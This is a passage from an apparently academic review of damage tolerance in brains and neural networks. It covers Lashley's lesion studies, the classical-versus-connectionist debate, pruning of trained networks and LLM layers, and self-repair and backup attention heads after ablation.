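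A more basic limit is that these quantities describe how parts influence the output while the network is intact, and the network may reorganise once a part is gone. Ay and Krakauer therefore use two measures for a knockout, one for what the node contributed and one for how much the network changes after losing it. The distinction also matters for language models, where some attention heads act as backups and change their output only after another head is ablated.

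### Lashley's maze experiments

Karl Lashley's experiments on rats, which he summed up in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), are the classic biological evidence for distributed storage. Lashley trained rats on mazes, removed different amounts of cortex from different places, and counted their errors. He operated on some rats before training, to test learning, and on others afterwards, to test memory.

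Lashley concluded that the more cortex a rat had lost, the more errors it made, which he called mass action. He also concluded that it made little difference which part of the cortex was lost, as if any part could do the work of any other, and he called this equipotentiality. He didn't claim this for every task. Telling light from dark, for instance, depended on the visual area at the back of the cortex. But the maze results look just like those of a superposed store, in which the effect of damage depends on its size rather than its location.

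Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that a rat learning a maze can use sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements, and that each depends on its own part of the brain. A lesion in one area removes one source of guidance and leaves the rest.

Storing different knowledge of the maze in separate sensory areas would produce both of Lashley's results. Suppose four areas of equal size each store their own knowledge, and losing any one adds ten errors. A lesion that destroys one area then adds ten errors wherever it is, which looks like equipotentiality. Destroying three areas adds thirty errors, which looks like mass action. Real lesions cut across the borders between areas and vary from rat to rat, so errors would rise fairly smoothly with lesion size, without steps, even though each kind of knowledge has a definite location.

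Hunter's explanation, unlike Lashley's, predicts that removing the visual cortex should do no harm to a rat that learned the maze blind, because the area matters only when rats use their eyes. Lashley reported in 1943 that blind rats lost the maze habit after damage to the visual cortex, so the area must do something in maze running besides seeing. This counts against the simplest form of Hunter's objection, but it hardly restores equipotentiality, because the visual cortex might have a second, equally local function, such as keeping track of where things are.

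The How Emotions Are Made page *Degeneracy and natural selection* gives a more recent interpretation, that Lashley was observing degeneracy and was wrong to infer that all neurons are equivalent. It agrees with Hunter that different structures can support the same performance. But it also says that Lashley's lesions left function undisturbed, whereas mass action means that performance declines in proportion to the damage, as it did in his rats. Degeneracy alone would more naturally predict little change until the alternative structures ran out.

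The maze experiments fit at least three accounts: superposed storage, several local stores, and a mixture of different structures that partly overlap. To choose between these accounts, an experimenter would have to know which sources of information each rat was using and test those sources one at a time.

### Disks, registers and symbols

The classical view of cognition, a rival to PDP models, holds that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, as in a computer program. The effects of brain damage seemed to count against this view, because an ordinary computer keeps each item at one address, whereas damage to the temporal cortex does not delete particular facts. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, include this argument among the reasons people gave for preferring connectionism, and reply that it has nothing to do with cognitive architecture.

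They argue that resistance to damage depends on how a system is physically built. A classical system needs memory registers, but a register can spread its contents over a large area. They mention optical and chemical storage, registers made of connectionist networks, and even old ferrite-core memories. Symbols that are adjacent in an expression can also be stored far apart in the machine.

Disk arrays are a good modern example. The first disk stores one bit, the second stores another, and the third stores their XOR, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If any one disk fails, the XOR of the other two recovers the missing bit. A program running on this machine manipulates symbols exactly as before, without detecting the failure.

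Fodor and Pylyshyn also warn that the units of a connectionist model may be mathematical conveniences with no particular place in the brain. If so, spreading an item over a thousand units doesn't protect it unless the item is also spread over neurons, because one small patch of tissue might implement all thousand units.

The figure of p^10 for ten copies also assumes that the copies fail independently. If all ten copies of each item lie side by side, a stroke that destroys half the tissue in one block destroys about half the items, and the spares save almost nothing. Even copies stored far apart can fail together because, as Fodor and Pylyshyn point out, a system that tolerates local damage may still fail when something else about its physical state changes, such as the voltage in a computer.

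Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that the brain's tolerance of damage doesn't show that the mind is a connectionist network. The inference to distributed storage is more modest. It is about physical implementation, so calling it a matter of implementation is no objection. They even concede that one kind of damage resistance appears to be incompatible with localization. That concession looks too generous, given how much damage ten well-separated copies can survive.

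Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered that Fodor and Pylyshyn had misunderstood where the tolerance comes from. They argued that a connectionist network tolerates damage because it gives similar things similar codes, not because it spreads those codes over space. If damage makes the pattern for PEACH unrecoverable, the network is likely to retrieve APRICOT, a similar concept. Spreading an arbitrary code over many places amounts to storing the same thing many times, and once damage corrupts that code, there is no sensible alternative to retrieve.

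Giving similar meanings similar codes makes the errors that remain after damage milder. It also explains why those errors might make sense, which copies and disk arrays don't. But it doesn't explain damage tolerance in general. Spare capacity protected the 50 patterns in the pattern associator even though they were random and none was similar in meaning to any other.

Symbolic systems, like connectionist networks, can give similar items similar codes. The Dewey numbers that libraries use are symbols, and they put dogs at 636.7 and cats at 636.8. A label that has lost its last digit still leads the reader to 636, animal husbandry, which is near the right shelf.

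Chater and Oaksford also remark that if classical systems could easily have all the attractive properties of connectionist ones, people would already be running PROLOG (a logic programming language) on such machines. Disk arrays partly meet this challenge because they protect stored data, but they don't protect against processor faults. It is much harder to make a long chain of symbolic operations tolerate errors in the middle.

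### A store with nothing in either half

Premise 2 of the argument from damage, that superposed storage predicts graceful degradation, also needs scrutiny. As the word network with a strict threshold showed, a single cut can break shared storage. In a simpler case from cryptography, no component holds any information about the item by itself.

To store a secret bit s across two places, we can toss a coin to get a random bit r, store r in one place and s XOR r in the other, and delete s.

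| Secret s | Coin r | First share: r | Second share: s XOR r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever the secret bit is, each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so neither share alone reveals anything about it. The XOR of the two shares recovers it exactly. This is a clear case of information with no location, yet if either share is lost, anyone holding the other can only guess the secret.

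The scheme extends to ten shares, where nine are random bits and the tenth is the XOR of the secret and all nine. Recovering the secret requires all ten shares. If each share survives with probability 0.5, the secret survives with probability 1 in 1,024, which is also the probability that ten copies would all be lost. Both stores are extended over ten parts. The explanation from LibreTexts that damage resistance comes from extension is therefore incomplete, because the parts must also carry overlapping information.

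The disk array uses the same operation as the two shares, but it can lose any one disk because it stores two bits on three disks, one more than the content needs. The two shares hold one bit, and both are needed to recover it because one of them is pure noise.

Adi Shamir published a scheme in 1979 that covers the range in between. It divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it. With ten shares and k = 5, the secret has a 98% chance of surviving if each share independently has a 25% chance of being lost. Its chance of surviving falls to 62% if each share has a 50% chance of being lost, and to 8% if each has a 75% chance. The designer sets the tolerance by choosing k, and the secret is equally nonlocal for every k above 1.

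Sharing a component among many items can make a store more vulnerable to damage. Suppose a store encodes 1,000 secret bits with the same coin toss r, so that it contains r and the value of s XOR r for each secret bit s. Damage to one of those values loses only one secret bit. Losing r, which all the items share, does the most damage because it leaves two possibilities, the correct set of 1,000 bits and the same set with every bit flipped, and no way to choose between them.

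Brains and trained networks probably don't store many memories this way, because units that add up weighted signals don't tend to compute XOR unless the task requires it. But the example confirms that premise 2 depends on how the shared parts combine, as the strict threshold suggested.

### Why training does not guarantee tolerance

A network may not tolerate damage even when the contributions of its parts simply add, as in the pattern associator. This matters to engineers who want to build neural networks into hardware, because chips contain faulty parts. Segee and Carter (1991) and Torres-Huitzil and Girau, in a 2017 review, rejected the common belief that trained networks are inherently fault-tolerant.

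A network with two hidden units and one output shows why. If both hidden units have an activation of 1 and the correct output is 1, the two outgoing weights only have to add up to 1, and infinitely many pairs of weights do.

| Weights | Output when intact | Output without the first unit | Output without the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 and −9 | 1 | −9 | 10 |

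All three networks perform perfectly in training. The first degrades gracefully when damaged, the second has one essential unit and one idle one, and the third goes badly wrong if it loses either unit. The third is still no less distributed than the first, because both units contribute to the answer and neither holds it alone.

The starting weights determine which solution training produces. Because both units have the same activation, the delta rule changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. Weights that start at 0 and 0 end at 0.5 and 0.5, while weights that start at 9.5 and −9.5 end at 10 and −9. In both cases, training stops because the error has fallen to zero. The Hebb rule in the pattern associator doesn't produce two huge weights that cancel, because every stored pattern adds a trace of the same size to every connection.

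If a designer wants tolerance, they can train for it by disabling units at random during training. Suppose each hidden unit drops out with probability p. The expected squared error for weights v and w is then

[1 − (1 − p)(v + w)]² + p(1 − p)(v² + w²)

The first term depends only on the sum of the weights, which is the same for all three networks. The second depends on the sum of their squares, which is 0.5, 1 and 181 respectively. Training against random losses therefore pushes the network towards many small contributions rather than a few large ones. Ordinary training on an intact network does this only by luck, or because the weights happened to start small.

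## Pruning tolerance in trained networks

Engineers can often prune more than half of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, even though ordinary training does not guarantee tolerance of damage. They can do this because they choose which weights to delete. They score each part by how much the network's performance seems to depend on it, remove the parts with the lowest scores, and usually retrain what is left. Both the selection and the retraining make the result hard to interpret as evidence about storage.

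### Scoring the weights

The simplest pruning score is the size of a weight, since a weight near zero passes on little signal. But a small weight can still matter if the output is sensitive to it. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989) therefore estimated how much the training error would rise if they set each weight to zero.

Changing the weights by small amounts d(k) changes the error E in two ways. One depends on the slope of E for each weight, and the other on its second derivatives h(j, k), which describe how the error surface curves. At the end of training the error is at a minimum, so the slopes are zero and only the curvature counts. Le Cun and colleagues also ignored the terms that involve two different weights. Deleting weight w(k) means changing it by −w(k), so its estimated cost is

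s(k) = ½ h(k, k) w(k)²

The neglected terms can matter a lot. For example, if the network with two hidden units whose outgoing weights v and w must add up to 1 has error ½(1 − v − w)², every second derivative is 1. If the weights are 10 and −9, deleting each one alone raises the error by 50 and 40.5 respectively, so the formula predicts an error of 90.5 for deleting both. The real error is 0.5, because the two deletions change the output in opposite directions and nearly cancel.

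Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*, kept these terms and used them to adjust the remaining weights after each deletion. In the example, such a method can delete the 10 and change the −9 to 1 without increasing the error. NETtalk, an earlier network that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,000 weights. Hassibi and Stork pruned a network for the same task to 1,560 weights and found that it generalized better.

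Le Cun and colleagues tested their own method on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. The formula predicted the damage well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the total. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights (60%) and leave the error almost unchanged on both training and test examples. Deleting weights at random did so much harm that the curve would not fit on the same graph. (Random deletion was an unusually severe test here, because the network reused its weights. Each one controlled about 39 connections on average.)

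Later work removed larger parts than single weights. In 2019 Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig found that a trained language model could do without many of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. In the same year Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) summarizes it as the claim that a sparse subnetwork performs the crucial computation because its starting weights happened to suit the task, and that a wide network is more likely to contain such a subnetwork.

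### Removing whole layers

Each layer of a modern language model takes a running total x, calculates f(x) and adds it to the total, so the next layer receives x + f(x). Deleting a layer removes its contribution and also changes the input to every later layer. The damage should be small if the layer hardly changes the total.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this idea to choose which layers to remove. They measured the angle between the totals entering and leaving each block of n layers and removed the block with the smallest angle, which was usually deep in the network. They then "healed" the model by retraining it briefly on at most 328 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text.

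Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, held roughly steady as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The fall came after 45–55% of the layers were removed from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models. Healing improved these scores only modestly.

Whether performance stays flat over a long range of pruning depends on the test. The healed models' error in predicting ordinary text rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed, even through the point where the exam scores collapsed. Llama-2-70B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, fell with any amount of pruning.

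Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found the same split in newer models. They removed 25% of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and retrained it on the original model's answers. The pruned model kept about 90% of the original's accuracy on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out a solution.

They also tried retraining under more favourable conditions, adjusting all the weights of pruned models on the originals' own solutions to GSM8K training problems:

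| Model | GSM8K score, original | After removing layers | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Mistral-7B did worse, recovering to only 11.3%, compared with its original score of 46.1%. Much longer retraining may not close the gap either. Minitron, a publicly released version of Llama-3.1-8B with half the layers removed, was retrained on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues gave it some further training, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score. They treat this result as only suggestive because Minitron's makers chose the layers and training data differently, and had reported better results after additional training in mathematics and code.

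These are small open models from 2024, and only the companies that build the largest models can prune them. Still, the newer results make it hard to call the deep layers useless.

### Three explanations of the same tolerance

A network may still work after pruning because some of its parts do nothing (unused capacity), because several parts do the same job (redundancy), or because each part contributes a little to many items (superposed storage).

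Three hypothetical stores each hold 50 items. The first has 500 units, of which 50 hold one item each and 450 are idle. The second also has 500 units, which hold ten copies of each item. The third is the pattern associator with 1,000 connections to each output.

Each weight in the associator is a sum of 50 traces, many of which cancel, so many weights end up near zero. If a share f of the total squared weight survives pruning, the signal-to-noise ratio at an output is √[N f / (P − f)], where N is the number of inputs and P the number of items. Randomly deleting a fraction p of the weights leaves f = 1 − p, which gives the formula used earlier. Deleting the smallest half of the weights removes only about 7% of the total squared weight, so it does no more harm than losing 7% of the connections at random. Deleting the smallest 90% does about as much harm as losing 57% at random.

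| Explanation | Half removed at random | 90% removed, least important first | How losses spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused capacity | About 25 items lost | No loss | Items vanish one at a time |
| Redundant parts | Usually no loss | No loss, if the experimenter updates the scores after each removal | Items vanish when their last copy goes |
| Superposed storage | 0.07% of outputs wrong | About 0.15% of outputs wrong | All items get slightly worse |

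All three stores survive the loss of their least important 90%. This result alone is almost no evidence for one explanation over the others, because it is very likely under each of them. A purely local store with enough idle parts passes the test perfectly and does slightly better than the superposed store.

Random removal is more informative, since it quickly damages the store with idle units, but it does not separate copies from superposition.

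The scoring step can also mislead. In the store with copies, every unit scores zero at first, because removing any single unit changes nothing. An experimenter who scores the units once and then deletes 90% of them is effectively deleting at random, and will lose about 17 of the 50 items.

Casper and colleagues tried to distinguish unused units from redundant ones in image-recognition networks. They call a unit prunable if the network gives nearly the same output without it, and redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of other units' activities. A redundant unit isn't always prunable. If a network has two hidden units that always have the same activity, each is redundant. With outgoing weights of 1 and 0, the second unit is prunable, but with 10 and −9 neither is, because removing either one greatly changes their combined contribution to the output. Redundancy therefore protects a network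 from losing a unit only if the remaining weights still produce nearly the same output.

The two kinds of unit also differed in trained networks. Casper and colleagues compared two groups of networks that differed only in the size of their random starting weights. In one group, wider networks withstood random removals much better than narrow ones. In the other, extra width added little robustness but made the units' activities more similar to each other. The accuracy of the intact networks did not fall with width in either group, so this difference could not be detected from accuracy alone.

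The leading explanation for why language models tolerate layer removal is that some of their capacity goes unused. *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarizes one proposed mechanism, the "Curse of Depth". Most models rescale the running total before each layer processes it, which stabilizes training but can leave deep layers passing their input through almost unchanged. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen-2.5 models underuse their depth across model sizes, training methods and task difficulties, although it acknowledges that its measures of depth are somewhat unstable.

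*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that computations in the second half of the layers depend very little on each other. When the researchers fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallow model to those of a separately trained deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seems to spread the same work over more layers, with each layer doing a little of it, which is closer to extended storage than to idleness.

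Whether a layer matters also depends on the task, just as some yeast genes mattered only under certain stresses. The layers that Gromov and colleagues could remove without changing the exam score were needed for word problems. The team suggests that shallow layers store knowledge and deep ones do more complicated calculations. The exam result would also fit if knowledge were spread through all the layers and the shallow ones held enough of it to pick the best of four options.

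### How retraining moves knowledge

Retraining can store an item in a part of the network that did not store it before. If someone deletes the first weight of the network with outgoing weights 1 and 0 and then retrains it, the idle second weight rises to 1 and the output is perfect again. An observer who sees only the retrained network might conclude that the first weight was unnecessary, or that both weights had stored the item before the deletion.

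In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) randomly deleted 25–50% of the filters in image-recognition networks. (A filter is a group of weights that detects one pattern anywhere in an image.) After retraining, the networks performed as well as ones pruned with the best methods of the time for scoring filters by importance. Mittal and colleagues concluded that recovery depended on the plasticity of the remaining filters and hardly at all on which ones they had removed. If that is right, a good score after retraining is very weak evidence of where the original network stored anything.

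But leaving out retraining can also mislead. Gromov and colleagues tried a cruder method, removing the deepest layers except the last. Without retraining ("healing"), exam scores dropped quickly towards chance, which would suggest that the removed layers held the knowledge. After healing, the scores were nearly as good as with the more careful method. Healing used only a few hundred million tokens of general web text, which could hardly have taught the model its exam subjects afresh. Most of the knowledge was therefore presumably still in the remaining layers, which could not use it until healing made their inputs similar to those they received in training.

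The GSM8K results are harder to interpret because the retraining data consisted of worked solutions to the same kind of problem as the test. The recovered points may therefore be partly repair and partly new learning. The points that stayed missing are more informative because they show that the remaining layers could not easily do what the removed layers had done.

### Losses that average scores hide

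In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image-recognition networks at each of several levels of pruning. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 76.7% to 72.6%. They then compared the change in each class's accuracy with the average change.

| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes that changed differently from the average |
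|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 50 such classes, so the 68 at the lightest pruning mean little. The later figures are far beyond chance. Among the affected classes, the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

Hooker and colleagues also looked at individual images on which the pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed, which tended to be unusual or difficult. The unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly. People who inspected a sample found that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images.

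This uneven loss may have occurred because the network stored rare images more weakly. As with the associator's double-strength item, it does not show that the network kept them in separate weights. Hooker and colleagues also pruned their networks gradually during training, so the sparse networks may never have learned the missing abilities.

Pruning can also affect some abilities more than others. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) deleted weights throughout models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, without retraining them. They tested how much they could delete before relative accuracy fell by more than 5% on each of two abilities: recalling facts from training and using information supplied in the prompt.

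On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the pruning limit was 30% of the weights. It rose to 50% when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, and to 70% when the model had to follow a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training. The models could also lose 60% of their weights and still learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt.

Jin and colleagues infer that a remarkably small set of weights is responsible for learning from the prompt. But a task that needs little capacity may survive on almost any large enough set of weights. In their control experiment, smaller unpruned models showed the same pattern as the pruned ones, with weaker recall of facts and nearly intact use of the prompt. The pattern therefore seems to reflect how much capacity each ability needs, and is little evidence of where either one is located.

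In this study, removing scattered weights impaired factual knowledge first, whereas exam knowledge outlasted mathematics when Gromov and colleagues removed whole deep layers. The studies also differed in whether models chose among four answers or had to produce one, which is harder. A claim that "knowledge survives pruning" therefore needs to specify what was removed and how knowledge was tested.

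Shrestha and colleagues looked more closely at how removing layers affects mathematics. One pruned model set up a word problem about chickens correctly but then multiplied 32 by 6 to get 364. To test whether such errors came only from writing long answers, they gave models short sums with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B clearly lowered accuracy on these too. After the model lost 25% of its layers and was retrained, it got about 50% right, down from 60%. Minitron, with half the layers removed, got 13%. Summaries of news articles stayed largely stable when a single layer was removed, so a summarization test would have missed most of the damage.

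### Networks that memorize

The more items the associator stores, the less damage it tolerates. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a similar idea in trained networks. They trained some image-recognition networks on correct labels and others on partly or fully shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing them. They then set increasing numbers of randomly chosen units to zero and measured accuracy on the training images without retraining.

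The networks that had memorized shuffled labels failed after fewer removals. Morcos and colleagues explain that memorizing takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit something the network uses. The effect also appeared among 200 networks of the same design trained on the same correctly labeled data. The five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

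Morcos and colleagues also tried dropout, which disables units at random during training. Networks trained on shuffled labels with a dropout rate of 10%, 20% or 30% tolerated the removal of up to about that fraction of their units, then declined quickly. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a network could withstand dropout by making just enough copies of each unit's information. The curve fits that account, but a superposed store with just enough margin would produce a similar one. Networks trained on correct labels tolerated removals well beyond the dropout rate.

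The more controversial result was that selective units, which respond strongly to one class of image and weakly to the rest, were not especially important. In a network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from removing it (0.095 on a scale from −1 to 1). In a network for small colour photographs, the correlation was negative (−0.43). Morcos and colleagues suggested that networks may not need selective units and might even work better without them.

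Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that average accuracy was the wrong measure. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a more selective unit did more damage to the worst-affected class, but less to average accuracy.

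The size of these losses is a little exaggerated, because picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit will always find some large drop. But chance would not explain why removing a bed unit harms youth hostels and bedrooms in particular. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found similarly uneven effects after removing 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer of a larger network. Some classes even improved, as some items in the associator do when it loses a connection.

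Zhou and colleagues then removed the units that mattered most to one class, one after another. Removing the first five lowered that class's accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing the same number of units at random had a negligible effect. Each class therefore depended on a fairly small group of units, but no single unit stored all of it, and some units served several classes. Neither the average score nor random removal would have revealed this mixture of local and shared storage.

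## Self-repair after a component is removed

A language model can lose an attention head that contributed heavily to its answer and still give nearly the same answer, because later components change their outputs when the head is removed. This happens within a single forward pass, without retraining. A small drop in performance is therefore a poor guide to what the head had been doing.

### Direct and total effects

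A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by d multiplies its odds relative to any other token by e^d. Since the logits are computed from the running total of the components' outputs, the logit of the right answer is roughly a sum of contributions from all the components.

A head's direct effect is its own term in this sum. To find how an ablation changes it, the experimenter replaces the head's output and holds every other component at its original output. For the total effect, they replace the head's output and let all the later components recompute theirs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two:

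self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 4.0 logits to the right answer, and ablating it removes all of that contribution. If the answer's logit falls by only 1.5, self-repair is 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5 logits. The head's own contribution multiplied the answer's odds by about 55, but removing the head divides them by only about 4.5. Measuring only the total effect would therefore put the head's contribution at 1.5 logits instead of 4.0.

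Self-repair can also be negative. If the logit had fallen by 5.0, later components would have caused 1.0 of that drop. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first clear case of self-repair came from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it continues a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", so they measured how far its logit exceeded the logit for "John". The model's last step is to find the right name earlier in the sentence and raise its logit. Three heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, did most of this.

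When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%. Other heads were now raising the right name's score, and the researchers labeled the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact network, four of these eight closely resembled the name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the wrong name, John.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, confirmed that the backups do the repair. Removing the name movers lowered the gap from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their original outputs, and the gap fell by a further 0.57 logits. That is only about half of the 1.11 logits the backups had added, perhaps because freezing them made other components respond.

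### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backups, since a network trained with it benefits from spare units. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

McGrath and colleagues studied a model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played (baseball). They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer (the block of neurons that follows an attention layer) one at a time, replacing the layer's output with its output for a different prompt. They repeated this with 15 such prompts.

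McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removal should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

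Later MLP layers also contributed to the repair. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the answer that the model currently favours. They lower it less after an attention layer that supported the answer is removed. Together, the two kinds of change restored about 70% of the lost logits at the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest. The balance shifted towards MLP layers with depth, and by layer 23 they accounted for almost the whole response.

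It is unclear why training would produce self-repair, since nobody removes layers from a model in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component, so spare capacity helps the network learn. Rushing and Nanda prefer what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves on a running guess about the next token. On this view, several heads can do the same job, and the earliest usually does it and signals that it is done. If that head is missing, the signal is missing too, so a later head does the job. As support, they point out that the backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text.

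*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the self-repair of one name mover grew as researchers trained the model further on the name task, even though they removed no heads during that training. This is limited evidence about how training affects self-repair, because it covers a single head, and training may simply have increased that head's contribution, leaving more to repair.

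### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs outside narrow tasks and when only one head is missing. They ran Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training data. They ablated each head separately and recorded the logit of the correct next token.

Self-repair followed the removal of many heads, including heads in other models, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, repair was close to zero on some tokens and larger than the head's direct effect on others, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

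Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no other head or MLP layer comes after them. The only step left is normalization, which divides the running total by a scale factor that grows with its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the scale factor before the ablation and S′ the one after it, then for a head with nothing but normalization after it

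change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose an answer has a logit of 12 and the removed head contributed 0.5 of it. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, which is a self-repair of 0.23. The 2% change in scale offsets nearly half the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not only to the head's share.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough. They used only the 2% of tokens where each head mattered most and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, because the raw percentages were too extreme to average.

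They also traced part of the MLP layers' response to small sets of neurons. Llama-7B's last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. When they removed one attention head, a single neuron in that layer restored 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Such neurons typically lowered the answer's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the removal. The neurons involved varied by prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of the tokens.

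### Backups, suppressors and rescaling

Any of these mechanisms could produce the self-repair of 2.5 in the worked example. In each row below, the head contributes 4.0 logits, and removing it lowers the output from 10.0 to 8.5.

| What changes | Intact network | After the head's removal |
|---|---|---|
| A backup starts contributing | 4.0 + 0 + 6.0 = 10.0 | 0 + 2.5 + 6.0 = 8.5 |
| A suppressor stops subtracting | 4.0 − 2.5 + 8.5 = 10.0 | 0 − 0 + 8.5 = 8.5 |
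| Normalization enlarges the rest | 4.0 + 6.0 = 10.0 | 0 + 1.42 × 6.0 = 8.5 |

(The last term in each sum stands for the rest of the network. An enlargement of 1.42 is much greater than a real model would show.)

When a backup compensates for the removed head, the total effect understates the head's contribution. The head supplied 4.0 logits, and the loss is only 1.5 because another component supplied 2.5 after the removal. With a suppressor, nothing takes over the head's work. The suppressor was already cancelling 2.5 of the head's 4.0 logits, so 1.5 is a fair measure of what the head added to the intact output.

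Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each mechanism contributes to self-repair on the name task. They removed the ten heads that did most to retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Of the 0.97 logits of self-repair, 0.51 came from other heads and MLP layers, 0.32 from suppressors that subtracted less, and the rest from normalization.

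They then compared six Pythia models of different sizes, trained on the same data in the same order. Removing a fixed number of heads would do different amounts of damage in different models, so they estimated the repair at a direct loss of 0.5 logits in each. The 410-million-parameter model made up slightly more than the full loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model made up only about 0.12 logits. One reason is that suppressors subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the large model has less suppression to release.

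The large model does have backup heads. In a related test with a direct loss of about 0.85 logits, freezing them increased the damage by about 0.30 logits, even though the attention heads outside the removed set had together added only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that many heads respond at once and partly cancel each other. One head accounted for 90% of the positive response in the billion-parameter model, while it took 34 heads to reach that share in the largest. These results cover only one kind of templated sentence, but they make it risky to assume that today's much larger models repair themselves as GPT-2 does.

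Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on. They argue that a part that seems to compensate was already opposing the removed part in the intact network, and that ablation only releases this opposition. They changed the signal by degrees because a full removal shows the network in just two states, which cannot test the idea.

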